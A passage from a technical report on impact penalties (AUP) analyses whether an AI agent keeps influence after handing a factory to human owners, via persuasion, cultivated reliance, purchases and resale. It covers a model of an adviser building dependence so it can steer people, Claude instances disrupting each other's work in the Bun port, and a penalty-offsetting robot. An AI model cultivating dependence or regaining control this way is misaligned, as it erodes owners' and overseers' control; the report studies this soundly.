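With a 10% chance of shutdown, the gain falls from 0.089 to 0.052. With a 50% chance, it falls to 0.003, whereas a lock that stops the agent half the time would leave a gain of 0.044. The agent loses nothing when a lock stops it, but a shutdown takes away everything it could already do. Credible monitoring can therefore lower the penalty much more than an unreliable lock.

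As with persuasion, the calculated penalty will be too low if the agent's model is wrong, for instance if it overestimates how closely the owners watch or how well a lock will hold. Among people, rules are often a poor guide to what someone with access will do. Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who ran Fairchild Semiconductor and its research department respectively, left to found Intel shortly after a scientist in Moore's department discovered a new way of making memory chips. Rajan and Zingales quote a former employee of both companies who said the founders set Intel up to steal the process. They also cite a finding that 71% of the firms on a list of young, fast-growing American companies had founders who copied or modified an idea from a previous job. The figure shows how widely people reuse what they learned through access, but much of that copying was probably legal, so it doesn't measure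 how often they break rules to do it.

### The port of Bun

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to translate 535,496 lines of it from the programming language Zig to Rust. The port took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 instances of Claude working at once at the peak. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

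Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner and others on the Bun team. It owned the code before and after the port, so Claude never transferred ownership to anyone. The closest thing to a handover was the merge, when Sumner himself added the new code to Bun's main version after the full test suite had passed on all six platforms. Anthropic also controls Claude and can retrain or withdraw it, which a company that hires someone else's AI to write its software can't do.

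Claude still helps to maintain Bun. A testing program runs around the clock and sends the bugs it finds to Claude, which submits fixes for people to review. By July this had produced about 15 proposed changes. Because a person must accept each change, p on this route is the chance that a reviewer accepts one that serves the goal in question.

That chance is probably small for a short fix, but the port added over a million lines. Sumner read a lot of the code, but he also relied on a test suite with more than a million checks and on other instances of Claude that he had told to look for faults. The port introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. These accidents are weak evidence of how often a deliberate change would get through, but they are a reason not to set p at zero.

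The port also provides a small example of the difference between permission and ability. Early on, some instances disrupted each other's work by running commands that discarded or set aside unfinished changes. Sumner had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. The instances could presumably still have run them, so an AUP calculation would have counted that ability in full. When stress tests threatened to overload the machine, Sumner decided that he needed "stronger isolation than 'please'" and used the operating system to limit memory and processor use. Such limits would change the calculation, but only to the extent that they held, and the machine still crashed several times.

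The owners can't end Claude's access to a copy of the new version, because Bun is open source and anyone can download it. But the Zig version was open source too, so Claude could still have used that if it had done nothing. The copy therefore adds only what the new version does better. Sumner reports 128 fixed bugs and speed gains of 2% to 5%. Under AUP these would raise attainable utility very little, even though the codebase is large and valuable.

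How much Claude still knows about Bun depends on what counts as the agent. A single instance loses its working memory when its session ends. A later instance can read the code and the porting guide that Sumner wrote with Claude, so the model as a whole can recover most of the knowledge. The human team has kept its knowledge because the port follows the old code so closely that Sumner says anyone who understands the Zig version will understand the Rust one. Bun's developers could therefore refuse Claude's help and continue more slowly without it.

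Claude also benefits from the port without having access to the code or a copy of it. Claude Code, the tool through which Claude does much of its programming work, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026) checked this by searching the installed program and found the names of 563 Rust source files. According to Sumner, the typical startup time on Linux fell from 517 to 464 milliseconds. A faster start helps slightly with almost any goal Claude could pursue through the tool. Revoking Claude's access to the code wouldn't remove this gain, because the gain comes from the owners' decision to run Claude Code on the code Claude wrote.

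## Persuading the owners

Anthropic's decision to run Claude Code on the ported Bun helped Claude slightly, and nobody had to persuade Anthropic to make it. Owners keep making decisions like that after a transfer, and they can agree to an agent's requests as well as refuse them. Even if the town cooperative changes every lock, takes over the signing key and trains its own mechanics, the agent can still write to the manager and propose that the factory switch from pumps to glass.

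If the manager agrees, the transfer is still real by all three tests. The cooperative can close this channel only by ignoring the agent or being hard to convince.

### How well a perfect persuader would do

Attainable utility assumes perfect planning, so p is the success rate of the best argument anyone could make to the owners, no matter how badly the real agent argues.

In a short talk posted on LessWrong under the username TurnTrout, Turner gave an odd example of this. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. Your average optimal value is probably still high, because some strange series of twitches would presumably incapacitate anyone who saw it, and an optimal policy would start with those twitches, though no real person could find them. Commenters cited epilepsy in support, but one called the idea only "plausible".

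By the same reasoning, there may be a letter that would get almost any manager to switch to glass, though nobody knows whether one exists. If it does, p is close to 1 for any agent that can send letters, and handing over the factory scores nearly the same as keeping it, about 0.111λ.

Turner's preferred solution was to ask how well a particular algorithm, such as a learning algorithm of roughly human ability, could achieve many goals in the same situation. For the factory, p would then be the success rate of the arguments this algorithm would find. Ben Pace, who was in the audience, asked how anyone could tell which plans an algorithm can find. Turner suggested limiting the data it receives or stopping its search after a set time, and said he had no clean answers yet.

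A commenter proposed using the agent's own expected performance if someone gave it the goal, and pointed out that an early step towards power might escape the penalty if it also helped with the agent's real task, because the agent could expect the penalty to restrain it later. Friendly weekly notes to the cooperative would be such a step, since they help the owners run the factory and also make them easier to persuade.

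The baseline matters too, because a persuasive agent might have talked the town into building a factory even if it had built nothing itself. Suppose the agent has a 25% chance of getting its way with the cooperative after a handover, and the same chance of persuading the town to build a factory and run it as the agent wants, which would take 100 steps. The gain from the handover then drops from 0.022 to 0.007, because the handover only saves the agent the 100-step wait. The penalty measures how much the factory adds to the agent's influence, so it can be small for an agent that already has a lot of influence.

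### An adviser that people stop checking

The eight-state example treats p as fixed, but people's willingness to follow advice changes with experience. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models this for an AI that can only send messages. In his example, a driver asks an assistant for directions. The assistant is usually right, so the driver stops checking, and a year later follows every turn and couldn't work out the route alone.

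In each round t, the world is in a state $x_t$ and the adviser sends a message $m_t$. The person follows the message with probability $\varepsilon_t$ and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The chance that the next state is y is therefore a weighted average of two chances:

$$\Pr(x_{t+1}=y)=(1-\varepsilon_t)\,T_0(y\mid x_t)+\varepsilon_t\,D(y\mid x_t,m_t)$$

Here $T_0$ gives the probability of each next state when the person acts alone, and D gives it when the person follows the message. The messages change nothing at ε = 0, while at ε = 1 the adviser in effect controls the person's actions.

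The adviser's own messages change ε:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=(1-\delta)\,\varepsilon_t+\eta(m_t)\,(1-\varepsilon_t)$$

Reliance, ε, fades at rate δ, and η(m) is how much a message m builds it. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. The factor 1 − ε slows growth as reliance rises. If ε is 0.20, δ is 0.05 and the message has an η of 0.10, the next value of ε is 0.95 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 0.27. An adviser that keeps sending such messages moves ε toward η/(η + δ), or about 0.67.

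Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee. For a utility u, which scores outcomes as a reward function does, this is the best total they can secure if the adviser sends the worst possible messages:

$$W_u(\varepsilon)=\max_{\pi}\Big[\min_{\sigma}\,V_u(\varepsilon;\pi,\sigma)\Big]$$

Here V is the expected total from the present state when the person follows policy π and the adviser follows message policy σ, with ε fixed throughout the calculation. His main lemma is that if ε′ ≥ ε, then $W_u(\varepsilon')\le W_u(\varepsilon)$ for every utility u, so more reliance never raises the guarantee.

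The proof shows that a more influential adviser can imitate a less influential one, and so can do at least as much harm. For example, an adviser with ε = 0.5 can send the messages of an adviser with ε = 0.2 in 40% of rounds and recommend what the person would have done anyway in the other 60%. The person then departs from their own plan in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of rounds, as they would with the weaker adviser.

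This argument relies on an assumption Oberman calls Echo, that the adviser can recommend anything the person could do, with the same results as if they had done it unprompted. An adviser that could only recommend pumps, but wanted the cooperative to make tents, would be worse off if the cooperative became more obedient. He considers Echo realistic for a language model, which can write almost anything.

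The second assumption, that people who don't follow the message act without using anything in it, is more restrictive. The model therefore excludes a manager who rejects a proposal to make glass but infers from it that glass prices must be rising and thinks of a different product. Oberman leaves open whether the guarantee falls steadily as ε rises when people learn from messages they reject. He also represents reliance with one number, although a cooperative might accept the AI's advice on repairs and ignore its advice on products. The guarantee describes the owners' power, which the AUP penalty leaves out, and doesn't require goals to be drawn at random.

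### Why sixteen rounds differ from fifteen

Whether an adviser would build reliance depends on what it gains. Oberman considers an adviser that earns the user's approval in each round. A plain, maximally helpful answer earns the most approval for its content, and a message that cultivates dependence earns c less. Each unit of ε also adds α to approval in every round, because a user who already defers to the adviser rates the same answer more highly. Cultivating dependence therefore lowers approval now and raises it somewhat in later rounds.

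In his example, α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01, reliance doesn't fade and the discount factor γ is 0.95. One cultivating message in the first round costs 0.1 and adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round. In a session of 15 rounds, 14 rounds remain, and their discounted total is

$$0.01\times(0.95+0.95^2+\dots+0.95^{14})\approx 0.097$$

This gain is smaller than the loss from cultivating dependence, so the best policy is to answer plainly throughout. A sixteenth round raises the total gain to about 0.102, which exceeds the loss, and cultivating dependence becomes the best policy. The same adviser with the same reward therefore makes the user more dependent only in the longer deployment.

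Patience has a similar effect. With these numbers, an adviser whose γ is below about 0.909 never cultivates, however long the relationship lasts. If the session never ends, his formula implies that an adviser with γ = 0.95 cultivates until ε reaches about 0.47. At γ = 0.996, the value used in the gridworld experiments, the adviser continues until ε reaches about 0.96.

Oberman concludes that a check at deployment can't bound the loss. An inspector may find that the user ignores the AI entirely on the first day, but the AI's messages then change the quantity the inspector measured. Oberman proves that no bound calculated from the starting value of ε alone, without the length of the relationship, can be better than the trivial one.

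These are theorems about a simple model, and Oberman calls the equation for reliance "deliberately a caricature". The example's values for η, c and α are illustrative, so the boundary between 15 and 16 rounds has no meaning for any real assistant.

### Reliance on the agent that built the factory

Oberman doesn't apply his model to AUP, and the translation below is this report's own. Let ε be the chance that the cooperative runs the factory as the agent advises in a given round. By the rule for a free channel, the average gain in that round is 0.089 × ε.

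Suppose the cooperative ignores the agent at first, so ε = 0 on the day of the handover. The agent then advises on maintenance, staffing and products, and each message has an η of 0.01. The table compares the agent's abilities at each point with those it would have had if it had never built the factory.

| Rounds since the handover | ε if reliance never fades | Scaled gain, to multiply by λ | ε if reliance fades at δ = 0.01 | Scaled gain, to multiply by λ |
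|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 0.14 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.015 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.070 | 0.43 | 0.048 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.106 | 0.50 | 0.055 |

If a round is a week and reliance doesn't fade, the owners follow 63% of the agent's advice after about two years. By then the agent has regained almost two thirds of what it would have had by keeping the factory, although the cooperative still has the title and every key and nobody has transferred anything since the first day.

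Each row treats ε as fixed from then on, as Oberman does in his definition of power. Exact attainable utilities would include the future growth, because an agent pursuing the auxiliary goal would begin to cultivate reliance at once. The discounted average of ε under that plan is

$$\frac{\gamma\eta}{1-\gamma(1-\eta-\delta)}$$

With γ = 0.996 and no fading, this is 0.71. The scaled penalty on the day of the handover is then 0.079, even though the owners are not yet following any of the agent's advice. With fading, the scaled penalty is 0.046.

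Rob Miles raised the same issue after Turner's talk. He asked whether someone in a box who can think of a good plan for getting out already has the power they would have outside. Turner called this the big issue with defining power by optimal value. For the factory, calculating the penalty exactly puts most of it at the start, while an agent that considered only its present influence would give the handover a penalty of zero. Whether that agent would lose any reward for the later growth depends on when the designer calculates the penalty.

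### Limits on influence and on memory

Oberman compares two safeguards that the conversation can't change. A cap keeps ε below a fixed level. A reset wipes the adviser's influence every τ rounds, for example by erasing its memory of the user.

A cap limits how much of the guarantee the person can lose from their present situation. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a cap of $\bar\varepsilon$, the loss is at most $\bar\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. At γ = 0.95 the largest possible total is 20, so a 1% cap limits the loss to 4, but a 5% cap limits it only to 20, which rules out nothing. Under a cap, the adviser still has a reason to build reliance up to the permitted level.

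Frequent enough resets remove that reason, as in the 15-round sessions, because the adviser loses its influence before it has gained more from it than it gave up to get it. But resets don't limit influence within a session. They give little protection to users who trust the adviser again as soon as a new session starts, or whom it can win over in a few messages.

Neither safeguard reverses what the adviser has already brought about. Oberman shows this with a world that has a good state and a bad state, where the bad state is permanent. If an adviser with a constant influence of 10% pushes for the bad state in every round, it has about a 90% chance of succeeding within 22 rounds. A cap also blocks good advice, and a reset discards useful memory. People can lose their own skills while they rely on the adviser, and a reset doesn't restore those skills.

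In the eight-state example, capping ε at 10% limits the scaled penalty for the handover to 0.011, a tenth of the penalty for keeping the factory. This limit holds only if the owners decide afresh in each round. If the agent can ask for something permanent, such as a standing right to choose the product, it needs to persuade them only once. With a 10% chance of doing so in every round and γ = 0.996, it gets about 96% of the gain from keeping the factory. The cooperative would therefore need to ban lasting concessions as well as cap ε.

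Resets affect AUP and the approval-seeking adviser differently. An agent pursuing an auxiliary goal aims for a particular product and would build reliance in sessions of any length. With resets every 15 rounds and η = 0.01, ε averages 0.067, so the scaled penalty drops from 0.079 to 0.007. If each message builds reliance 20 times as fast, ε averages 0.68 in the same sessions and the penalty is 0.075.

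### AI persuaders against debaters and canvassers

To measure how persuasive AI systems already are, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

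The human persuaders included ordinary online workers, competitive debaters and canvassers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They helped choose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

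| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in agreement compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader did reliably better than the AI.

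Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the AI's lead to how much information it could supply. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with participants' sense that their partner had made things up.

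The fourth experiment tested behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from the firm, which had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

The effects had mostly faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level the researchers couldn't detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first.

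### From opinions to a production line

None of these figures is a value of p. A shift of 13 points in average agreement doesn't mean that 13% of people will do what the AI asks, and people lose nothing by changing an answer on a survey. The donation study is more relevant to p because people gave up real money. But a participant risked at most £1 of a bonus, while a cooperative that retools for glass could lose a season's income. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the results may differ when more is at stake.

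The owners also know their business, and the AI's lead was smaller among participants who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 for those who knew less). Owners can check a claim about costs against their own accounts, and they have time to do so. The participants didn't know their persuaders, but owners may trust an AI because it built a working factory. They may also trust a foreman who disagrees with the AI because of the foreman's own record. The experiments didn't test the effect of either record.

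Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the results of persuasion studies have not carried over to the real world because AI systems can win arguments but can't make people listen. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts about AI persuasion in elections, where most voters never have a long conversation with a campaign's chatbot. It applies less to a cooperative whose owners already listen to the AI and ask it every week how to run their machines.

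The fading of these effects is only partly reassuring. An opinion that lasts a week does little for a campaign if the election is months away, but a contract that the manager signs during that week still binds the cooperative after the manager changes their mind. For decisions the owners can revise, the agent would have to keep persuading them, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

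Shared ownership can help, but not against a strong persuader. Suppose five board members decide by majority and the agent has the same independent chance of persuading each one. If that chance is 30%, the agent has a 16% chance of winning the vote, but if it is 70%, the agent has an 84% chance. Members who talk to one another aren't independent, so the real figures could be higher or lower.

Even so, the experiments are informative about the quantity that AUP uses. They tested existing models with one chosen strategy, and a perfect persuader would do at least as well at changing opinions and getting small donations. The results give little support for setting p to zero because the owners are experienced and well prepared. Preparation didn't make the debaters as persuasive as the AI, and participants who knew the issue well still moved further when they talked to it.

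The experiment with the slowed-down AI suggests that a cooperative could reduce the agent's influence by accepting only short messages from it and waiting before replying. In the study, similar limits removed the AI's lead, but it was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater, who moved people by almost 10 points.

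## Buying the output or the asset

A cooperative that accepts only short messages from the agent, and waits a week before replying, may still fill its orders. If a goal requires glass, the agent can order and pay for it. The owners agree because they profit from the sale, so the agent needs no clever argument.

### Output, rent and buying back

Buying the factory's products requires the least from the agent. It needs money or something else the cooperative wants, such as repair work or software, and a way to pay, such as a card, a bank account or a person who will pay on its behalf. The cooperative must also be willing to sell what the goal requires. A cooperative that sells bicycles to anyone may refuse to retool its factory for one customer who wants glass.

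Renting gives the agent the right to decide what the factory makes for an agreed period, such as the night shift for a year. The agent needs money, a contract, and owners willing to let someone else direct their machines. Under current law, a person or a company would also have to sign the lease for it.

Buying the factory back reverses the transfer, but it requires one large payment, someone who can hold the title, and owners willing to sell the whole factory, which in a cooperative probably means a vote. Hart and Moore explain that the owner of a firm can dismiss one worker and keep everything else, while a dissatisfied customer can only stop dealing with the firm as a whole. If the manager refuses to make glass, an agent that owned the factory could replace the manager and keep the furnaces, but an agent that is only a customer has to go elsewhere.

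An agent that sold the factory to the cooperative, instead of giving it away, has the money to buy it back. If the contract also lets the agent repurchase the factory at a fixed price at any time, the owners can't refuse, so the agent never really gave it up.

### The eight-state example with a price

The auxiliary goals in the eight-state example score situations, not money, so a price affects a goal's score only through what the agent gives up to pay it. Suppose that buying the factory's output lowers the agent's score by 0.1 in every step. For a given goal, let u again be the best score among the agent's own four situations and v the best among the factory's four. The agent buys only if v − 0.1 is greater than u, which is true for about 31% of goals. If the output were free, the agent would use the factory for half of them.

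To find the average gain, take any score t between 0 and 0.9. Buying carries the agent past t if its own best score is below t, which has probability $t^4$, and the factory's best score is above t + 0.1, which has probability $1-(t+0.1)^4$. Adding this up over all values of t gives

$$\int_0^{0.9}\big(1-(t+0.1)^4\big)\,t^4\,dt\approx 0.049$$

The agent gained 0.089 by owning the factory, so a price of 0.1 removes a little under half of the gain.

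| Price per step | Average gain per goal | Scaled penalty, to multiply by λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same as owning the factory) | 0.089 | 0.111 |
| 0.05 | 0.067 | 0.083 |
| 0.10 | 0.049 | 0.061 |
| 0.20 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The agent could also buy the factory back. At γ = 0.996, a cost of 0.1 in every step adds up to a discounted total of 25, out of a largest possible 250, so a single payment that costs the agent 25 leaves it with the same gain of 0.049. A lease is worth less because it ends. If the agent can rent the factory for 100 steps at 0.1 per step and the owners never renew, it gains 0.016.

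All this assumes that the cooperative will make any of the four products to order. If it sells only bicycles, the agent's gain from buying at a price of 0.1 is 0.018. Owners who sell from a fixed catalogue and refuse special orders therefore cut the agent's gain from buying by nearly two thirds, without turning away ordinary customers.

The source of the money also matters. An agent with a budget that it can't use for anything else gives up nothing by spending it, so the price is effectively zero until the money runs out. An agent without money may be able to earn some. If it would have to work for 25 steps, with no score during that time, to earn enough to buy the factory, the gain is 0.054. Because attainable utility assumes the best available plan, an agent that could find paid work counts as able to buy, even if its account is empty on the day of the handover.

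### How owners and outsiders divide the gain

If the cooperative knew how much the glass was worth to the agent, it could bargain instead of charging a fixed price. Suppose a goal gives glass a score of 0.90 and the agent's own best situation 0.70, and making glass costs the owners nothing. If the two sides split the surplus of 0.20 equally, the agent pays 0.10 and ends with 0.80. The agent keeps half the surplus for every goal, so its average gain is half the average surplus of 0.089, or 0.044. If retooling costs the owners the equivalent of 0.05 per step, there is less to divide and the agent's average gain falls to 0.033.

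Hart and Moore's example of the chef and the tycoon assumes equal division, so someone who doesn't own the asset still gets a share of what it earns. According to Schmitz, an economist at the University of Cologne, their theory starts from the idea that ownership matters in later negotiations when contracts are incomplete. An owner who can manage without the other side has less reason to give it anything.

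For example, suppose the factory earns 160 a month with the agent's help. If it would earn nothing without the agent, the whole 160 depends on their agreement, so each side gets 80. If the cooperative could earn 100 alone, the two sides bargain only over the extra 60, and the agent gets 30. If a local mechanic could also do the agent's job equally well, the agent gets only 10. The 10 comes from Hart and Moore's rule for several parties, which averages what each one adds over every order in which they could join. The agent adds 60 only if it joins after the owners and before the mechanic, which happens in one order out of six.

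The agent could use this income to pay for its purchases. An agent that gives away the factory but remains the only one able to repair it keeps a source of money, and the owners have a reason to grant its requests. Training the mechanic to do the repairs reduces that income and gives the owners less reason to grant the requests.

### Asking first, then buying

The agent may be able to persuade the owners as well as pay them. Suppose it first asks the cooperative to make what its goal requires, with a 25% chance of success, and buys at a price of 0.1 if the cooperative refuses. Its average gain is

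$$0.25\times 0.089+0.75\times 0.049\approx 0.059$$

Persuasion alone gives 0.022 and buying alone gives 0.049, which add up to 0.071. This sum is too high by 0.012 because both channels lead to the same four situations. An agent that has already persuaded the owners to make glass gains nothing from being able to buy it as well. The 0.012 is the value of the purchases that the agent would no longer need to make.

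Because of the overlap, the owners also achieve less by closing one channel. If they ignore every request but keep selling, the agent's gain drops by 0.010, from 0.059 to 0.049, although persuasion alone added 0.022. If they stop selling to the agent but still listen to it, the gain drops by 0.037. To find out how much a safeguard helps, a designer has to calculate the agent's abilities with all the remaining channels open.

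The calculation assumes that asking is free and doesn't affect the price. But the agent might argue the price down from 0.1 to 0.05, which would raise the gain from buying to 0.067. Or its request might show the owners how much it wants the glass and lead them to charge more.

### What a stranger could do

The agent could do all of this even if someone else had built the factory. A trader in the next town could also write to the cooperative or buy its glass, so it may seem unfair to penalize the agent for opportunities that are open to everyone.

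Suppose the owners are a little more willing to listen to the agent than to an outside trader, because the agent built a factory that works. The agent has a 25% chance of persuading them and the trader has a 10% chance, and both can buy at 0.1. If the trader also starts with four situations, the factory raises the trader's average score by 0.053 and the agent's by 0.059. The agent gains 0.006 more than the trader, but its scaled penalty is 0.074 because the penalty is based on its full gain of 0.059.

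The AUP penalty includes the factory's full effect on the agent's prospects because the formula compares those prospects with and without the factory. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner notes that AUP does not assign blame, so an agent that creates a powerful successor receives about the same penalty as one that becomes powerful itself. Here, the agent is penalized because the factory gives it more to buy, even though humans own the factory.

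In the eight-state example, a factory that sells to everyone therefore can't score zero unless the agent has no means to trade. Taking away its bank card is not enough, since it might work for the cooperative in exchange for glass or ask a friend of the project to buy some. The example assumes that nobody else makes these products. If the town already imported all four at a price of 0.2, the agent could have gained 0.025 by doing nothing, and a local factory that charges 0.1 would add only 0.024. If the imports cost 0.1, being able to buy from the factory would add nothing.

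A designer could subtract the stranger's gain and penalize only the remainder. This would remove most of the penalty for ordinary trade, but it would ignore a real change in what the agent can do. The designer would also need a rule for choosing the stranger. A trader with no money and a 10% chance of persuading the owners gains only 0.009 from the factory, and an agent with a large budget has a considerable advantage over that trader.

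### Whether AI agents can pay

AI agents already spend money, though usually under someone else's name. In April 2026, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, opened a shop in San Francisco managed by Luna, an agent based on Claude. The founders signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate credit card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, an article on the Ukrainian site bzh.life that relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Luna found painters and other contractors on Yelp, instructed them by phone and paid them. Luna also applied for a loan, but Andon Labs obtained the permits and legally employs the staff.

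So an agent in Luna's position can easily buy output, but renting or buying back a factory would depend on a company's signature. Andon Labs also offers Pion, a platform that gives agents access to email, phones and banking, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Google and more than 60 other organizations have worked on a payment protocol in which cryptographically signed "Mandates" authorize an agent's transactions.

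It is less clear how freely these agents act. Fortune (2026) describes Andon Labs' shops and cafés as having no human decision-makers. But an SFGate reporter who visited the San Francisco shop, quoted by Slashdot, wrote that people still have to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions. One clerk said it was almost as if he were running the store alongside an AI with a checklist.

An agent that needs human approval to buy has to persuade the approver as well as pay the cooperative. Anthropic imposed this requirement in the second phase of *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which a version of Claude called Claudius ran a small office shop, by giving the agent no payment interface. If an approver allows half of an agent's purchases, and a refusal leaves the agent no worse off, the expected gain from buying at 0.1 drops from 0.049 to 0.025.

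### How well they trade

In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic let agents trade without any such check. In December 2025, 69 employees each had a Claude agent with a budget of $100 to buy and sell their belongings in an office marketplace. The employees gave instructions beforehand and had no say in the bargaining. The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. Anthropic notes that the policy and legal frameworks for agents that transact on people's behalf don't exist yet.

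Anthropic also ran versions of the market in which Claude Opus 4.5 represented some people and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 represented others. For the same item, an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less on average than a Haiku buyer, and an Opus seller received $2.68 more. The buyer's saving was about 12% of the mean price of $20.05. A 12% saving on a price of 0.1 would raise the agent's gain in the eight-state example from 0.049 to about 0.053. People with the weaker agent got worse deals but rated them as equally fair, so a cooperative that bargains through a weak AI might not notice that it is selling for too little. This was only a pilot, with small sums and volunteers from one company.

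*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested buying in a simulated market, where agents for up to 100 customers dealt with agents for up to 300 businesses. It scored each purchase as the value of a fully met need minus the price, much as the eight-state example does. When the software gave the buying agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still with longer lists of results. Going from three results to 100 reduced customers' total benefit by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a good one.

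An agent that wants to buy from a factory it built knows who the seller is and what the machines can make, so the results for ideal search are more relevant. They suggest that 2025 models could already get most of the benefit of a simple purchase. It is less clear whether they would choose sensible purchases over months. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that the agent managing Andon Labs' café ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches.

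### Whether they can earn

Income is currently the weakest part of the purchase channel. Claudius lost money in the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, and Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius". In the second phase, with newer models, better tools and fixed procedures, loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Luna has done worse. By September 2026 its $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, and its sales were far below the cost of running the AI.

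In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and run them for profit in the real world. Its page shows 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes the same day. Together they had made 12 sales, and all 15 had lost money, between $18 and $503 each.

These agents had little time and ran small, odd businesses, so their losses are weak evidence of what a capable agent could earn from a company that already wants its work, such as maintaining a factory. The results also show only what the agents did, whereas attainable utility measures the best they could do. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the nearest practical test, which measures how much money a model has after running a simulated vending business for a year, with dishonest suppliers and failed deliveries. A score on that test is at best a lower bound on the quantity in the AUP formula.

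The price also depends on the seller. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added an AI chief executive to make Claudius more disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Both agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of 400 pounds of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who tested a machine of this kind manipulated it into giving away its entire stock. If the cooperative left its order desk to an agent like that, the price would be close to zero, and the agent that built the factory could get almost as much from the factory as if it had kept it.

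## When the penalty is counted: building, holding and handing over

So far, building the factory and giving it away have been a single action in the eight-state example. In practice, months may pass between them, and the agent controls the factory in the meantime. If the designer calculates a separate penalty for each step, an agent that hands the factory over can lose more reward than one that keeps it. Whether it does depends on the baseline and on what would happen to the factory if the agent did nothing.

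### Three baselines

With the simplest baseline, the starting state, the penalty compares the agent's present abilities with those it had on the first day. Turner and colleagues point out that this penalizes changes that would have happened anyway, such as the movement of a clock's hands. If the harbour in the eight-state example silts up by itself, the agent has three situations left, and its scaled penalty is 0.063 at every step from then on. It could escape the penalty by dredging the harbour, even if nobody wanted that. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) lists such interference among the bad incentives that a poor baseline can create.

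The inaction baseline compares the present with the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The harbour would have silted up in that world too, so the agent is not penalised for it. But this baseline also lets the agent lower its penalty by undoing its own work, which researchers call offsetting. Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing items thrown away by mistake. It rescues a vase, collects the reward and then throws the vase away to avoid a penalty, because the vase would have been destroyed if the robot had never acted.

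Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) list offsetting as a problem with the inaction baseline, along with chaotic environments and situations in which doing nothing is unsafe. Chaos makes the baseline hard to use in practice for a factory, because ten years after it opens, nobody can calculate what the town would have been like without it.

The published AUP formula uses the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with a no-op from the current state. That state includes the effects of everything the agent has already done. Turner and colleagues chose this baseline partly so that the penalty would count each action only once. Under the inaction baseline, the robot would be penalized for the rescued vase at every step for as long as the vase stayed whole.

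Under the stepwise baseline, the agent is therefore penalized for building a factory but not for holding it afterward, even for ten years. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* notes a related gap, that the agent is not penalized for side effects that would also follow from the no-op. If an agent driving a car does nothing, the car will soon crash, so the crash is part of the baseline. A default of following the road would be better, but it is hard to define without reference to the task.

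### The cost of letting go

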